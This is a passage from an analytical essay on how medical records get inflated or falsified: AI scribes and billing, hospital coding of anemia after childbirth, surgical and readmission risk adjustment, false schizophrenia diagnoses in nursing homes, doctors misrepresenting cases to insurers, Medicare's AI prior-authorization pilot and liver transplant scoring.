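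Trilliant Health, whose main customers are hospitals and health systems, considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated systems. That doesn't follow, because one badly chosen default in a widely sold product could overstate thousands of visits without a conspiracy. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, was more careful in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, calling it a "hunch" that the tools were correcting years of under-coding and saying there was no hard evidence either way.

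Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, used a better comparison. They followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from January 2023 to April 2025. They compared the change in adopters' billing with the change in other physicians' billing over the same weeks, adjusting for factors including visit length and patients' recorded illnesses.

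Physicians who adopted AI scribes gained 1.81 relative value units (RVUs) a week compared with other physicians, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week. UCSF reports these gains as 5.8 percent and 2.8 percent, so extra visits account for roughly half of the additional RVUs, and slightly higher billing per visit accounts for the rest. The two groups had followed parallel trends before adoption, which makes the result more believable, but physicians chose whether and when to start, so those planning to take on more patients might well have signed up first.

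Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often, which UCSF took as a sign that the notes "met payer standards." An editorial quoted in Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* said the gains came "without compromising billing integrity." A denial rate can't establish billing integrity, because insurers may not read the note, and those that do check the claim against it. If the scribe invented a detail, the note would still support billing for it. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the extra RVUs came from more services, accurate coding or upcoding.

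Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues found a smaller gain in a larger study, which compared 1,809 clinicians who used AI scribes at five academic medical centers with 6,771 who did not. According to Advisory Board, which belongs to the health services company Optum, users had 0.49 more visits a week and brought in $167 more a month, or about $2,000 a year.

Aslim and colleagues came closest to an experiment. They studied 1,868 physicians at a large academic network that gave out access to AI scribes in stages, without telling physicians in advance when they would get it. Comparing physicians who had access with those still waiting avoids much of the self-selection at UCSF. Access added about 35 RVUs per physician a month. Aslim and colleagues report this as 21 percent of the earlier average of 226.8, but it is 15 percent. Physicians with access also had five or six more appointments a month, and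 about three more visits at level 4 or 5.

The economists interpret this as a shift toward more complex patients. They say it reflects care physicians really delivered, because a scribe records visits more completely, but they did not check notes against visits to test this. Their averages may not show a shift at all. At Trilliant's six systems, 53 to 73 percent of returning patients' visits were at level 4 or 5 in 2024. If this network was similar, a doctor who saw five or six more patients of the same kind would add about three such visits. The extra appointments don't explain the whole gain, since six more level 5 visits by returning patients would add only about 17 RVUs. The rest may have come from procedures or from error in the estimates.

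Riverside reported 11 percent more RVUs after adopting Abridge, though it had no comparison group. Frazier told Healthcare Brew that doctors were not seeing more patients, but that the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 had risen by 4 percentage points and the share at level 5 by 1 point. Even if that entire 5-point shift had been from level 3 to level 5, RVUs per visit would have risen by less than 6 percent, so something else must have contributed.

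Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the UCSF amount. Health systems with large gains have more reason to publicize them, so I would not treat either figure as typical.

### Anemia after childbirth

Hospital stays involve much larger sums. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that works with the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, analyzed stays from April 2022 to March 2025. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) identified the tenth of hospitals where the share of stays billed with complications had grown most. For deliveries, they split hospitals by whether use of the code for acute blood loss anemia had grown by more than 30 percent, then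 counted how often each group billed for the anemia and how often it gave a blood transfusion.

| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays billed with complications, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Stays billed with complications, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Deliveries with the anemia code, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Deliveries with a transfusion, high-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
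| Deliveries with the anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Deliveries with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The high-growth hospitals started with lower coding rates than the others, which would be consistent with leaving diagnoses out, but their rates kept rising after they caught up. In their maternity wards, use of the anemia code tripled while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Some contrast was inevitable because the researchers chose these hospitals for their growth.

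Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, argues in its *Payer study* (2026) that a missing transfusion does not make the diagnosis false, because doctors often treat this anemia with iron or simply monitor it. He is right, and this limits what the transfusion figures can prove. Still, if serious bleeding had tripled, transfusions should have risen far more than they did.

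The best evidence of misreporting comes from a chart audit at one hospital system whose coding was among the most extreme in the country. The share of its maternity stays coded for anemia rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. A Blue Cross insurer reviewed some of these cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5 percent of the system's maternity patients in 2024 had anemia that met the criteria.

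An insurer ran that audit, and Wennberg and colleagues do not say how many charts it covered or exactly what criteria it used. The coders may have done nothing wrong, since a doctor's statement is enough for them to assign a code. But more complete recording would not normally produce a failure rate above 80 percent.

Inpatient costs per member rose 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding. To estimate coding's share, they compared actual costs with what the insurers would have paid if the mix of complicated and uncomplicated stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. This removes the effect of price increases, but if patients became sicker, the method would count the added cost as coding.

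Hospitals say that patients did become sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an aging population, simpler cases moving out of hospitals, and a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. However, that index is an average of DRG weights, so it rises when hospitals record more complications, even if patients are no sicker.

AI's role is even less certain. Wennberg and colleagues did not identify which hospitals in their data used AI tools. Luke Chalker, the data company's chief product officer, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the jump in codes coincided with the spread of scribes while care stayed much the same. But according to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, documentation staff review maternity charts at some hospitals and not others, and these reviewers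 often record this anemia. A hospital that started such reviews in 2023 could show the same jump without using AI.

BCBSA, the insurers' national association, announced that AI-enabled coding may account for $2.3 billion in spending nationwide. Wennberg and colleagues' paper does not contain that total. Wennberg and colleagues estimate $22 million for the anemia code over the whole study period, but BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* presents the same $22 million as the cost of one year.

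The association published another estimate in September 2026, of $942 million for its member insurers between 2023 and 2025. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into better-paid categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association noted that a single laboratory value may be enough to suggest such a diagnosis, which makes it easy for AI tools to find. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports the toolmakers' reply that they are correcting years of under-documentation. Both accounts can be true of the same patient if a blood test was abnormal but nobody thought the result needed treatment.

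### Checking the note against the visit

Trilliant suggests that insurers who suspect overbilling should audit the bills, since scribes create a digital record of every visit. But GAO warned in July 2026 that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, and the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps them for 30 days. An insurer that questions a bill three months later would have only the signed note.

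GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and considered their overall effect on health spending uncertain. Its account is a short technology briefing, and its staff did not audit any bills. Some accuracy figures come from vendors. In Abridge's own tests, its speech recognition caught 97 percent of medical terms, and a separate checking system caught 97 percent of statements in the notes that the conversation did not support. Neither figure measures how often the remaining errors affect a bill. A misspelled drug name probably won't change the bill, but an invented second illness could move a visit to level 4 and mislead any model later trained on the notes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of research on hospital technology, mentions both invented and omitted content, and omissions could lower a bill.

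Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. To find out whether scribes inflate billing or correct it, auditors would also need recordings of visits where doctors wrote their own notes. A coder could assign each visit a level from the recording alone and compare it with the level billed. If doctors without scribes were billing level 3 for visits that the coder placed at level 4, the vendors would have a strong case that scribes correct underbilling. This method would work less well for hospital stays, where many of the disputed diagnoses come from test results that nobody discusses aloud.

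### One level lower

Some insurers already downcode claims, meaning they reduce the billed level, without waiting for such audits. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. Advisory Board puts the average difference at about $50 a visit. At that rate, downcoding 61 of a physician's visits a year, or slightly more than one a week, would cancel the entire UCSF gain. The UCSF data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began, so the steady denial rate doesn't show what happened afterward.

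The AHA objects that insurers often use software to cut payments without reading the notes, and that they often reverse the cuts when a hospital appeals. Those reversals suggest that some of the reduced bills were accurate, although hospitals presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. The association also accuses insurers of portraying their members as sicker when the government sets the insurers' payments and healthier when a hospital sends a bill. MedPAC's findings on Medicare Advantage partly support that complaint, but they do not show whether the hospitals' codes are right.

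A program that flags doctors with unusually many high-level bills will also flag those with unusually sick patients. It gives every doctor a reason to write longer notes, because a thorough note helps win an appeal and a scribe makes one easy to produce. Dai and colleagues expect some insurers to go further and lower their basic rates as scribes spread. A small practice that never bought a scribe would then be paid less without having had the extra income.

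## Diagnoses that improve a quality rating in surgery, hospitals and nursing homes

More recorded illness can improve the quality rating of a surgeon, hospital or nursing home, even when the entry itself earns nobody any money.

### Expected deaths

A surgeon who takes on the sickest patients will lose more of them than one who takes easy cases. To compare the two fairly, analysts divide the number of patients who died by the number they would have expected to die. The expected number comes from a statistical model, which estimates each patient's chance of dying from the risk factors on file, such as age, kidney failure or lung disease. Adding up those chances gives the expected deaths. New York, which pioneered public ratings of heart surgery, multiplies the ratio by the statewide death rate:

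risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people and 6 of them die, in a state where 3 percent of such patients die. The model gives patients with chronic lung disease a 5 percent chance of dying and everyone else 2 percent. If the surgeon's records show lung disease in 20 patients, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.05 + 180 × 0.02, or 4.6. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.30, which is multiplied by the state's 3 percent to give a risk-adjusted rate of 3.9 percent, well above the state average. The next year the surgeon treats 200 similar patients and again 6 die, but the records show lung disease in 70 of them. Expected deaths rise to 6.1, the ratio falls to 0.98, and the risk-adjusted rate drops to just under 3 percent, slightly better than the state average.

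The extra 50 diagnoses may all be true. Perhaps the surgeon used to note only lung disease bad enough to complicate the operation and now notes mild cases too. But if the model's 5 percent came from patients with worse disease, the surgeon gets too much credit for the mild cases. The rating improves by the same amount whether the diagnoses are true or false.

If every surgeon in the state began recording more diagnoses, analysts could re-estimate the model on the new data, and expected deaths would again add up to actual deaths. If only some did, the surgeons who had not changed their recording would look worse than before. Comparisons over time are more vulnerable to changes in recording because they usually apply one set of weights to several years of records.

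### Heart surgery in New York

In 1989, New York began collecting risk factors for every coronary bypass operation, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It began publishing hospitals' death rates in 1990, and surgeons' rates became public in 1991 after the newspaper *Newsday* sued for them. Hospitals reported their own patients' risk factors.

Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994), who analyzed the data with the state, reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41 percent, from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. The actual death rate fell only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. If both pairs of figures are right, the expected death rate rose by about a third in three years.

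In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported that the share of surgical patients recorded with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent between 1989 and 1991. Recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7 to 7.6 percent, and kidney failure from 0.4 to 2.8 percent. Green and Wintfeld calculated that increases in recorded risk explained about two fifths of the fall in the risk-adjusted death rate. Heart failure is unlikely to have become four times as common among these patients in two years, so much of the increase probably came from changes in what hospitals wrote down.

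State health officials replied that hospitals had left out many risk factors at first and that later reports were more complete. That is plausible, since a kidney failure rate of 0.4 percent looks low for people sick enough to need heart surgery. According to its regular report, *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State*, the health department also checks the data by looking for unusual rates of a risk factor, comparing hospitals' submissions with other state databases, and having reviewers verify samples of cases against medical records. These checks make it riskier to invent a diagnosis, but they don't show how many of the entries added between 1989 and 1991 were false.

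Deaths are much harder to misreport than lung disease, so the unadjusted death rate is a useful check. Eric Peterson and colleagues used Medicare data to calculate it in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (1998). Between 1987 and 1992, the death rate within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 percent among older patients in New York and by 19 percent nationally. Part of the improvement was therefore real, due to changes either in the care or in who received it.

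The mix of patients receiving surgery may well have changed. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* summarizes research which found that doctors and hospitals under such ratings avoided all types of heart surgery for sicker patients, who then had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Peterson and colleagues, however, found no increase in New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery. If surgeons did turn away the sickest, the true risk of the patients they operated on was falling while the recorded risk rose, and recording may have had a larger effect than Green and Wintfeld estimated.

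The ratings were still useful. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who picked a top-performing hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Ratings built mostly on false entries would be unlikely to predict deaths that well. The New York evidence supports both genuine change and more complete recording. Some hospitals may also have misreported, but the statewide figures can't show how many.

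### Readmissions and a longer claim form

About a fifth of Medicare hospital admissions lead to another admission within 30 days, as Ody and Cutler (2019) note in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*. Congress decided in March 2010 to penalize hospitals with more readmissions than expected. The penalties began in October 2012 and first covered patients treated for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The expected rate depends on the diagnoses that hospitals record, so a hospital can look better by keeping patients from coming back or by recording more diagnoses.

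Readmissions fell substantially, and according to Harvard Medical School's *Fewer Hospital Readmissions*, most observers credited the program. But in *Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) found that hospitals were recording patients as sicker than before, and attributed well over half of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions to that change. Because hospitals had a reason to record more illness, this looks a lot like gaming.

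Ody, Msall and colleagues give a more mundane explanation in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (2019). Medicare changed the electronic format for hospital claims during the same period, and the new format had room for more diagnoses. Suppose a patient has twelve recorded conditions and the old format holds nine. Three are left off the claim, although the doctor wrote all twelve in the chart. When the new format includes all twelve, the same patient looks sicker, so the expected readmission rate rises and the risk-adjusted rate falls.

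The timing supports this account. The New York Times (2019) reported that researchers studying seven million Medicare hospitalizations saw a distinct drop in January 2011. That was ten months after Congress passed the law and 21 months before the first penalties. Christopher Ody, who led the study, told the newspaper it was "a stretch" to think even one hospital would work out the trick in a month.

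Ody and colleagues found that allowing for the new form reduced the measured decline in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions by 48 percent. They then corrected for the lower starting readmission rates of the comparison groups in earlier studies. If readmissions fall by a tenth everywhere for reasons unrelated to the penalty, a group that starts at 22 percent drops by 2.2 percentage points, while a group that starts at 15 percent drops by only 1.5. The larger drop can then look like an effect of the penalty. After this second correction, the decline for targeted conditions at hospitals subject to the penalty was statistically indistinguishable from the decline in two comparison samples. Either the program had no effect, or it reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated.

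The sudden increase in recorded illness is therefore best explained by more complete recording, which Medicare made possible. Some hospitals may also have used the extra space to list doubtful diagnoses. Even without the readmission penalty, they had a reason to do so, because complications raise the payment for a stay. But none of these studies compared the added codes with patients' charts, so they provide no direct evidence of misreporting. Genuine change is also possible, though smaller than it first appeared.

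Ibrahim and colleagues could be right about how much recorded severity mattered even if no hospital gamed its coding. To avoid mistaking other coding changes for gaming, analysts can check whether codes also increased for conditions or hospitals that the penalty did not cover. They can also look at unadjusted readmissions, which don't depend on how many diagnoses fit on a form.

### Schizophrenia in nursing homes

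Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia, but they also sedate people, and nursing homes have long given them to people with dementia who are agitated or wander. The drugs increase these patients' risk of death. CMS began publishing each home's rate of antipsychotic use in 2012 and added it in 2015 to the star ratings that families use to compare homes. The rate excludes residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, for whom the drugs may be appropriate, as Chen and Grabowski (2023) explain in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*. The homes report these diagnoses themselves, on a standard assessment of each resident.

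The incentive here is stronger than in heart surgery, because the diagnosis removes the resident from the calculation. In a home where 25 of 100 residents take antipsychotics, the rate is 25 percent. If staff record schizophrenia for 15 of those 25, the rate falls to 10 of 85, or 12 percent, though the residents still take the same drugs. Several states also base Medicaid incentive payments on the measure.

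Schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens, twenties or early thirties, so a wave of new cases in nursing homes is suspicious. Thomas, Gebeloff and Silver-Greenberg (2021) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Phony diagnoses hide high rates of drugging at nursing homes*, that schizophrenia diagnoses among residents had risen 70 percent since 2012. Delusions, hallucinations and other typical symptoms had become less common over the same period, according to a summary of the investigation.

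The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) compared nursing homes' assessments of their residents with Medicare claims. In 2021 it reported that nearly a third of the residents listed as having schizophrenia had no Medicare claims for it. In 2022 it found that the number of residents with such an unsupported diagnosis had risen 194 percent between 2015 and 2019. In 2019 these diagnoses were concentrated in 99 homes, where at least a fifth of residents had one.

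Chen and Grabowski found an even larger mismatch in 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8 percent of quarterly reports of schizophrenia had a matching diagnosis in the previous year of claims. Homes also failed to report about 12 percent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in prescription claims, which further lowered their reported rates.

A diagnosis can be true even when no claim supports it. A resident who has had stable schizophrenia for forty years may go a year without a bill that mentions it, and private Medicare insurers' data are incomplete. A matching claim doesn't prove the diagnosis either, because a doctor can put the same false diagnosis on both documents.

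### A large problem in some homes

*Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use* (Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues, 2019) compared nursing homes that had to report the measure publicly with homes that did not. It found no immediate change when reporting began in 2012, but from 2014 the diagnoses that exempt residents from the measure increased in homes that had to report, especially among residents aged 65 and over. This is better evidence than the national trend that the measure affected recording, because a general change in how doctors diagnose schizophrenia should have appeared in both groups.

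Nationally, however, the increase was small. *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2024) describes research by Theresa Shireman's team on residents with dementia in 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018. The share with an exempting diagnosis rose from 2.2 percent to a peak of 2.9 percent. The share was higher in for-profit homes and fell in nonprofit ones. Shireman attributes the modest increase to nurses' and prescribers' awareness of the risks of antipsychotics.

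These findings are more compatible than they appear in the headlines. An increase from 2.2 to 2.9 percent is only 0.7 percentage points, but almost a third more diagnoses, and a national average can hide a few homes where the diagnosis became routine. The burden also seems to have been uneven by race. Schizophrenia diagnoses increased significantly among Black residents with dementia after the federal campaign against antipsychotics began, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

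Brown also reports that antipsychotic prescribing in nursing homes fell from 23.9 percent in 2011 to 14.1 percent in 2020. An increase of 0.7 points in exempting diagnoses could explain only a small part of that fall, even if every additional diagnosis was false. Much of the fall was probably a real change in prescribing, though some of it may have occurred because homes failed to report some of the drugs.

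### What staff told inspectors

The strongest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from nursing home staff. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia to Mask the Misuse of Antipsychotic Drugs* (2026) draws on 40 inspections that CMS completed between 2018 and 2021. Inspectors read residents' files and interviewed staff, residents and families. A director of nursing told them that everyone in the business knew "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures."

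At one home, the reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80 percent to 5 percent within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses. If the home had 100 residents, 80 of whom took antipsychotics, and nobody stopped taking the drugs, it would have needed to diagnose 79 residents with schizophrenia to reach 5 percent.

Some homes used software that flagged residents taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis and prompted nurses to add one. At another home, a nurse practitioner gave dozens of residents the diagnosis in a single day after a call saying the drugs were "triggering something." Several homes changed assessments they had already sent to CMS, blaming data entry errors, but inspectors determined that the original versions had been accurate.

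Company officials allegedly organized some of this. Staff at two homes described instructions to use a "schizophrenia umbrella" of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and anxiety, any of which would justify a schizophrenia diagnosis for a resident on antipsychotics. Some staff objected, but said their director of nursing would not sign an assessment until they added the diagnosis. At some homes, staff added it without a doctor's statement, which a hospital coder would need.

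Doctors took part too, and ratings were only one of their reasons. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old with schizophrenia without seeing or examining them, and acknowledged that he did so because he had prescribed antipsychotics. Others wanted to avoid a citation from inspectors or to satisfy the pharmacist, who must review each resident's drugs every month and question any antipsychotic without an adequate reason. Because of the false diagnoses, staff sometimes attributed infections and other urgent problems to schizophrenia and did not look for the real cause.

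These inspections establish misreporting at particular homes, but not how common it was. HHS OIG chose the 40 reports partly because they contained citations for inappropriate antipsychotic use, and it did not independently verify what the inspectors had written.

### The audits that began in 2023

CMS tested off-site audits in 2022 and began conducting them routinely in January 2023. Auditors ask selected homes for the records behind their schizophrenia diagnoses. According to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, auditors want to see how the clinician assessed the resident, what symptoms staff observed over time and how the clinician ruled out other conditions, and they do not accept a checklist of symptoms alone.

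A nursing home that fails a schizophrenia audit gets one star for its overall quality measures and for its long-stay measures for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by one star. CMS also hides the home's antipsychotic rate for a year. LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits* explains that a home can instead admit to errors and submit a plan to correct them, though a consultant said that clients who did so received the same penalty as homes that fail.

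About a year into the program, CMS told the trade publication McKnight's Long-Term Care News that it had contacted "hundreds" of homes and that about half had admitted to erroneous diagnoses. At the other homes where auditors found errors, files generally lacked the psychiatric and medical evaluations and notes on behavior needed to support the diagnosis. LeadingAge could not obtain official pass rates but heard from members that few homes were passing.

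Those results don't mean that half of all nursing homes misreport. CMS reportedly aimed the audits at homes with unusually many new diagnoses, and admitting an error may have seemed safer than defending a poorly documented diagnosis. The audits also test documentation, not whether the resident is ill. Some people arrive with a diagnosis made decades ago by a psychiatrist whose records nobody can find. Early in the program, a consultant told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that several clients had heard they failed over a single unsupported diagnosis. Steven Levenson, a doctor who spent 43 years as a nursing home medical director and chart reviewer, had seen cheating but doubted it was the main explanation for the diagnoses.

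In August 2024, one caller on a CMS conference call said that her nursing home had corrected everything on the auditors' list but still had one star for quality after more than a year. CMS replied that it did not restore ratings automatically and sometimes audited a home again before doing so, according to McKnight's Long-Term Care News. LeadingAge New York's *CMS to Lift Temporary Pause in Quality Measures Rating Adjustments Due to Schizophrenia Audits* (2025) reports that CMS later paused the rating cuts, then resumed them in September 2025.

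### Checking the diagnosis against claims

In January 2026, CMS stopped relying only on nursing homes' own assessments to measure antipsychotic use. Under the new method, described in *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), CMS checks insurance claims for each exempting diagnosis and also counts antipsychotic prescriptions that homes leave off their assessments. CMS calculated that this change would raise the measured national rate of antipsychotic use from 14.64 to 16.98 percent.

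Judging by Chen and Grabowski's older data, either correction alone could account for most of the increase, so it should not all be attributed to false diagnoses. The new method also wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia at first, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide* (2026). CMS fixed this in April and said the effect on scores was not significant.

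CMS argues that HHS OIG's findings predate the audits and the new measure, and that CMS's own inspectors first discovered the false diagnoses. It asked HHS OIG to close all three recommendations, which include more monitoring of homes that share an owner, but HHS OIG still lists them as open. The new measure should detect a false schizophrenia diagnosis that a nurse adds to an assessment without a doctor's involvement, but it will be less effective when a medical director writes the same false diagnosis on the claim.

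## Records written to win care for a patient: insurance coverage and transplant lists

The false schizophrenia diagnoses protected nursing homes and didn't help the residents. Doctors also alter records to help patients get a treatment or an organ that they would get later or not at all under the rules.

### What doctors admitted

*Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) reports a 1998 survey mailed to a random national sample of 1,124 practicing US physicians, of whom 720 replied. The survey asked whether doctors had done any of three things to get insurers to cover care they thought a patient needed: exaggerated how sick the patient was, changed the diagnosis on a bill, or reported signs or symptoms the patient did not have. Of those who replied, 39 percent said they had used at least one of these tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year.

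The most common practice was exaggeration, which 28 percent of the doctors had done, often to prevent an early discharge from the hospital, according to Relias Media's *Study*. Twenty-four percent had changed diagnoses, and 10 percent had recorded symptoms that did not exist. Some had evidently done more than one of these.

According to Relias Media's *Reports From The Field*, the doctors who used these tactics were more likely to believe that good care requires "gaming the system," to have had patients ask them to deceive an insurer, to feel rushed during visits and to have many Medicaid patients. Just over half of them said they used the tactics more often than five years earlier. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were not significantly less likely to use them. California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS* reports that 37 percent of all respondents said patients asked them to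 deceive insurers at least sometimes.

*Is Lying to Insurance Companies Acceptable?* (Apgar, 2000) summarizes a survey in which Freeman and colleagues gave internists invented cases and asked whether a doctor should deceive an insurer to get the patient treated. About 58 percent approved of deception for heart bypass surgery, about 35 percent for a screening mammogram, and fewer than 3 percent for cosmetic nose surgery. The internists seem to have weighed the patient's need, which is some evidence that they were not simply careless about the truth.

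In *The "Hassle Factor"* (2002), Rachel Werner and colleagues also varied how hard it was to appeal the insurer's refusal. Most doctors preferred to appeal, and only about one in nine would misrepresent the facts. But doctors were more willing to misrepresent them when the appeal took longer or was less likely to succeed.

These surveys show that many doctors thought some deception acceptable and that a good number practiced it, but they are a poor guide to how many records were false. In Wynia's survey, the true share of doctors who used the tactics could be anywhere from 25 percent, if none of the doctors who didn't respond used them, to 61 percent, if all of them did. "Sometimes" could mean twice a year or twice a week. The answers about diagnoses are especially hard to interpret, because a doctor who bills a visit under the patient's anemia instead of their fatigue has changed the diagnosis,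 though the patient may have both. Only the question about nonexistent symptoms clearly describes misreporting. What doctors approve in an invented case may also differ from what they would sign in a real one.

### Approval in advance, with AI

An insurer that requires prior authorization must approve a treatment before the doctor gives it, and it bases that decision largely on the records the doctor sends. Private Medicare insurers already use AI in these reviews, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Traditional Medicare seldom required advance approval until January 2026, when CMS began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures and, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, first applied to services provided on January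 15.

Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI to do so. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. A low quality score cuts a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF, a digital rights group that sued for records of the program.

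Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of these, Virtix, denied more than it approved. Between January and March, CMS sent letters challenging four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, also describes reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the program, but CMS wrote the letters itself. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports similar complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape.

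The effect on what doctors write is harder to find. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after further review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of the requests that failed at first later succeeded. A request for a spinal injection might fail at first because the rules require four weeks of physical therapy and the request doesn't mention any. The doctor might then send the therapist's notes they had forgotten to include, send the patient back for a missing fourth week, or falsely report that the patient had completed four weeks. The 84 percent would include approvals obtained in any of these ways.

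According to RISE's *New report*, providers in the pilot reported that elderly patients were making return visits solely to strengthen their documentation. The notes from such visits can still be accurate.

The first study of WISeR's effects found significant declines in use of the services it covers (Brown University, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the care they did not get (University of Minnesota, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*). A count of services also doesn't show how many of the remaining requests were truthful. KFF had expected a modest effect in the first year because relatively few people use the covered services (*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*). The pilot continues, and in July 2026 the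 Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

Teddy Rosenbluth's New York Times article *In Constant Battle With Insurers, Doctors Reach for a Cudgel* (2024) reports that doctors also use AI tools. It describes a rehabilitation doctor in Illinois who drafted requests with AI software that draws on the patient's records and the insurer's coverage rules. The doctor said that insurers now approved about 90 percent of the requests, up from about 10 percent. This is one person's estimate, and the improvement could come entirely from true facts that earlier letters had left out. But software that tailors letters to the insurer's rules can also make a weak case look strong. If it makes honest appeals quick, Werner's results suggest that fewer doctors would be tempted to lie. Testing either possibility would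 require comparing the AI-drafted letters with the patients' charts.

### How a liver list ranks patients

Moving one patient up the liver transplant list moves others down, because a donated liver can go to only one person (or occasionally two, if surgeons split it). An insurer that pays for one patient's injection can usually pay for the next patient's too.

Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands that assigns organs in eight European countries, ranks most liver patients by a number called the MELD score. Patients with acute liver failure or in need of several organs come first. The score runs from 6 to 40 and predicts the chance of dying within three months without a transplant, from about 1 percent at the bottom to 98 percent at the top. The version in use in Germany at the time of the scandal needs three blood tests. Bilirubin, a yellow waste product, builds up when the liver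 fails to clear it. The INR rises when blood clots slowly, because the liver makes clotting proteins. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, as they often do in advanced liver disease. The formula uses natural logarithms:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, making the kidneys look healthier than they are. The formula therefore uses the maximum creatinine value, 4.0, for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week or continuous treatment for 24 hours, according to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*. The rule makes medical sense, but it lets a record of dialysis override the measured creatinine.

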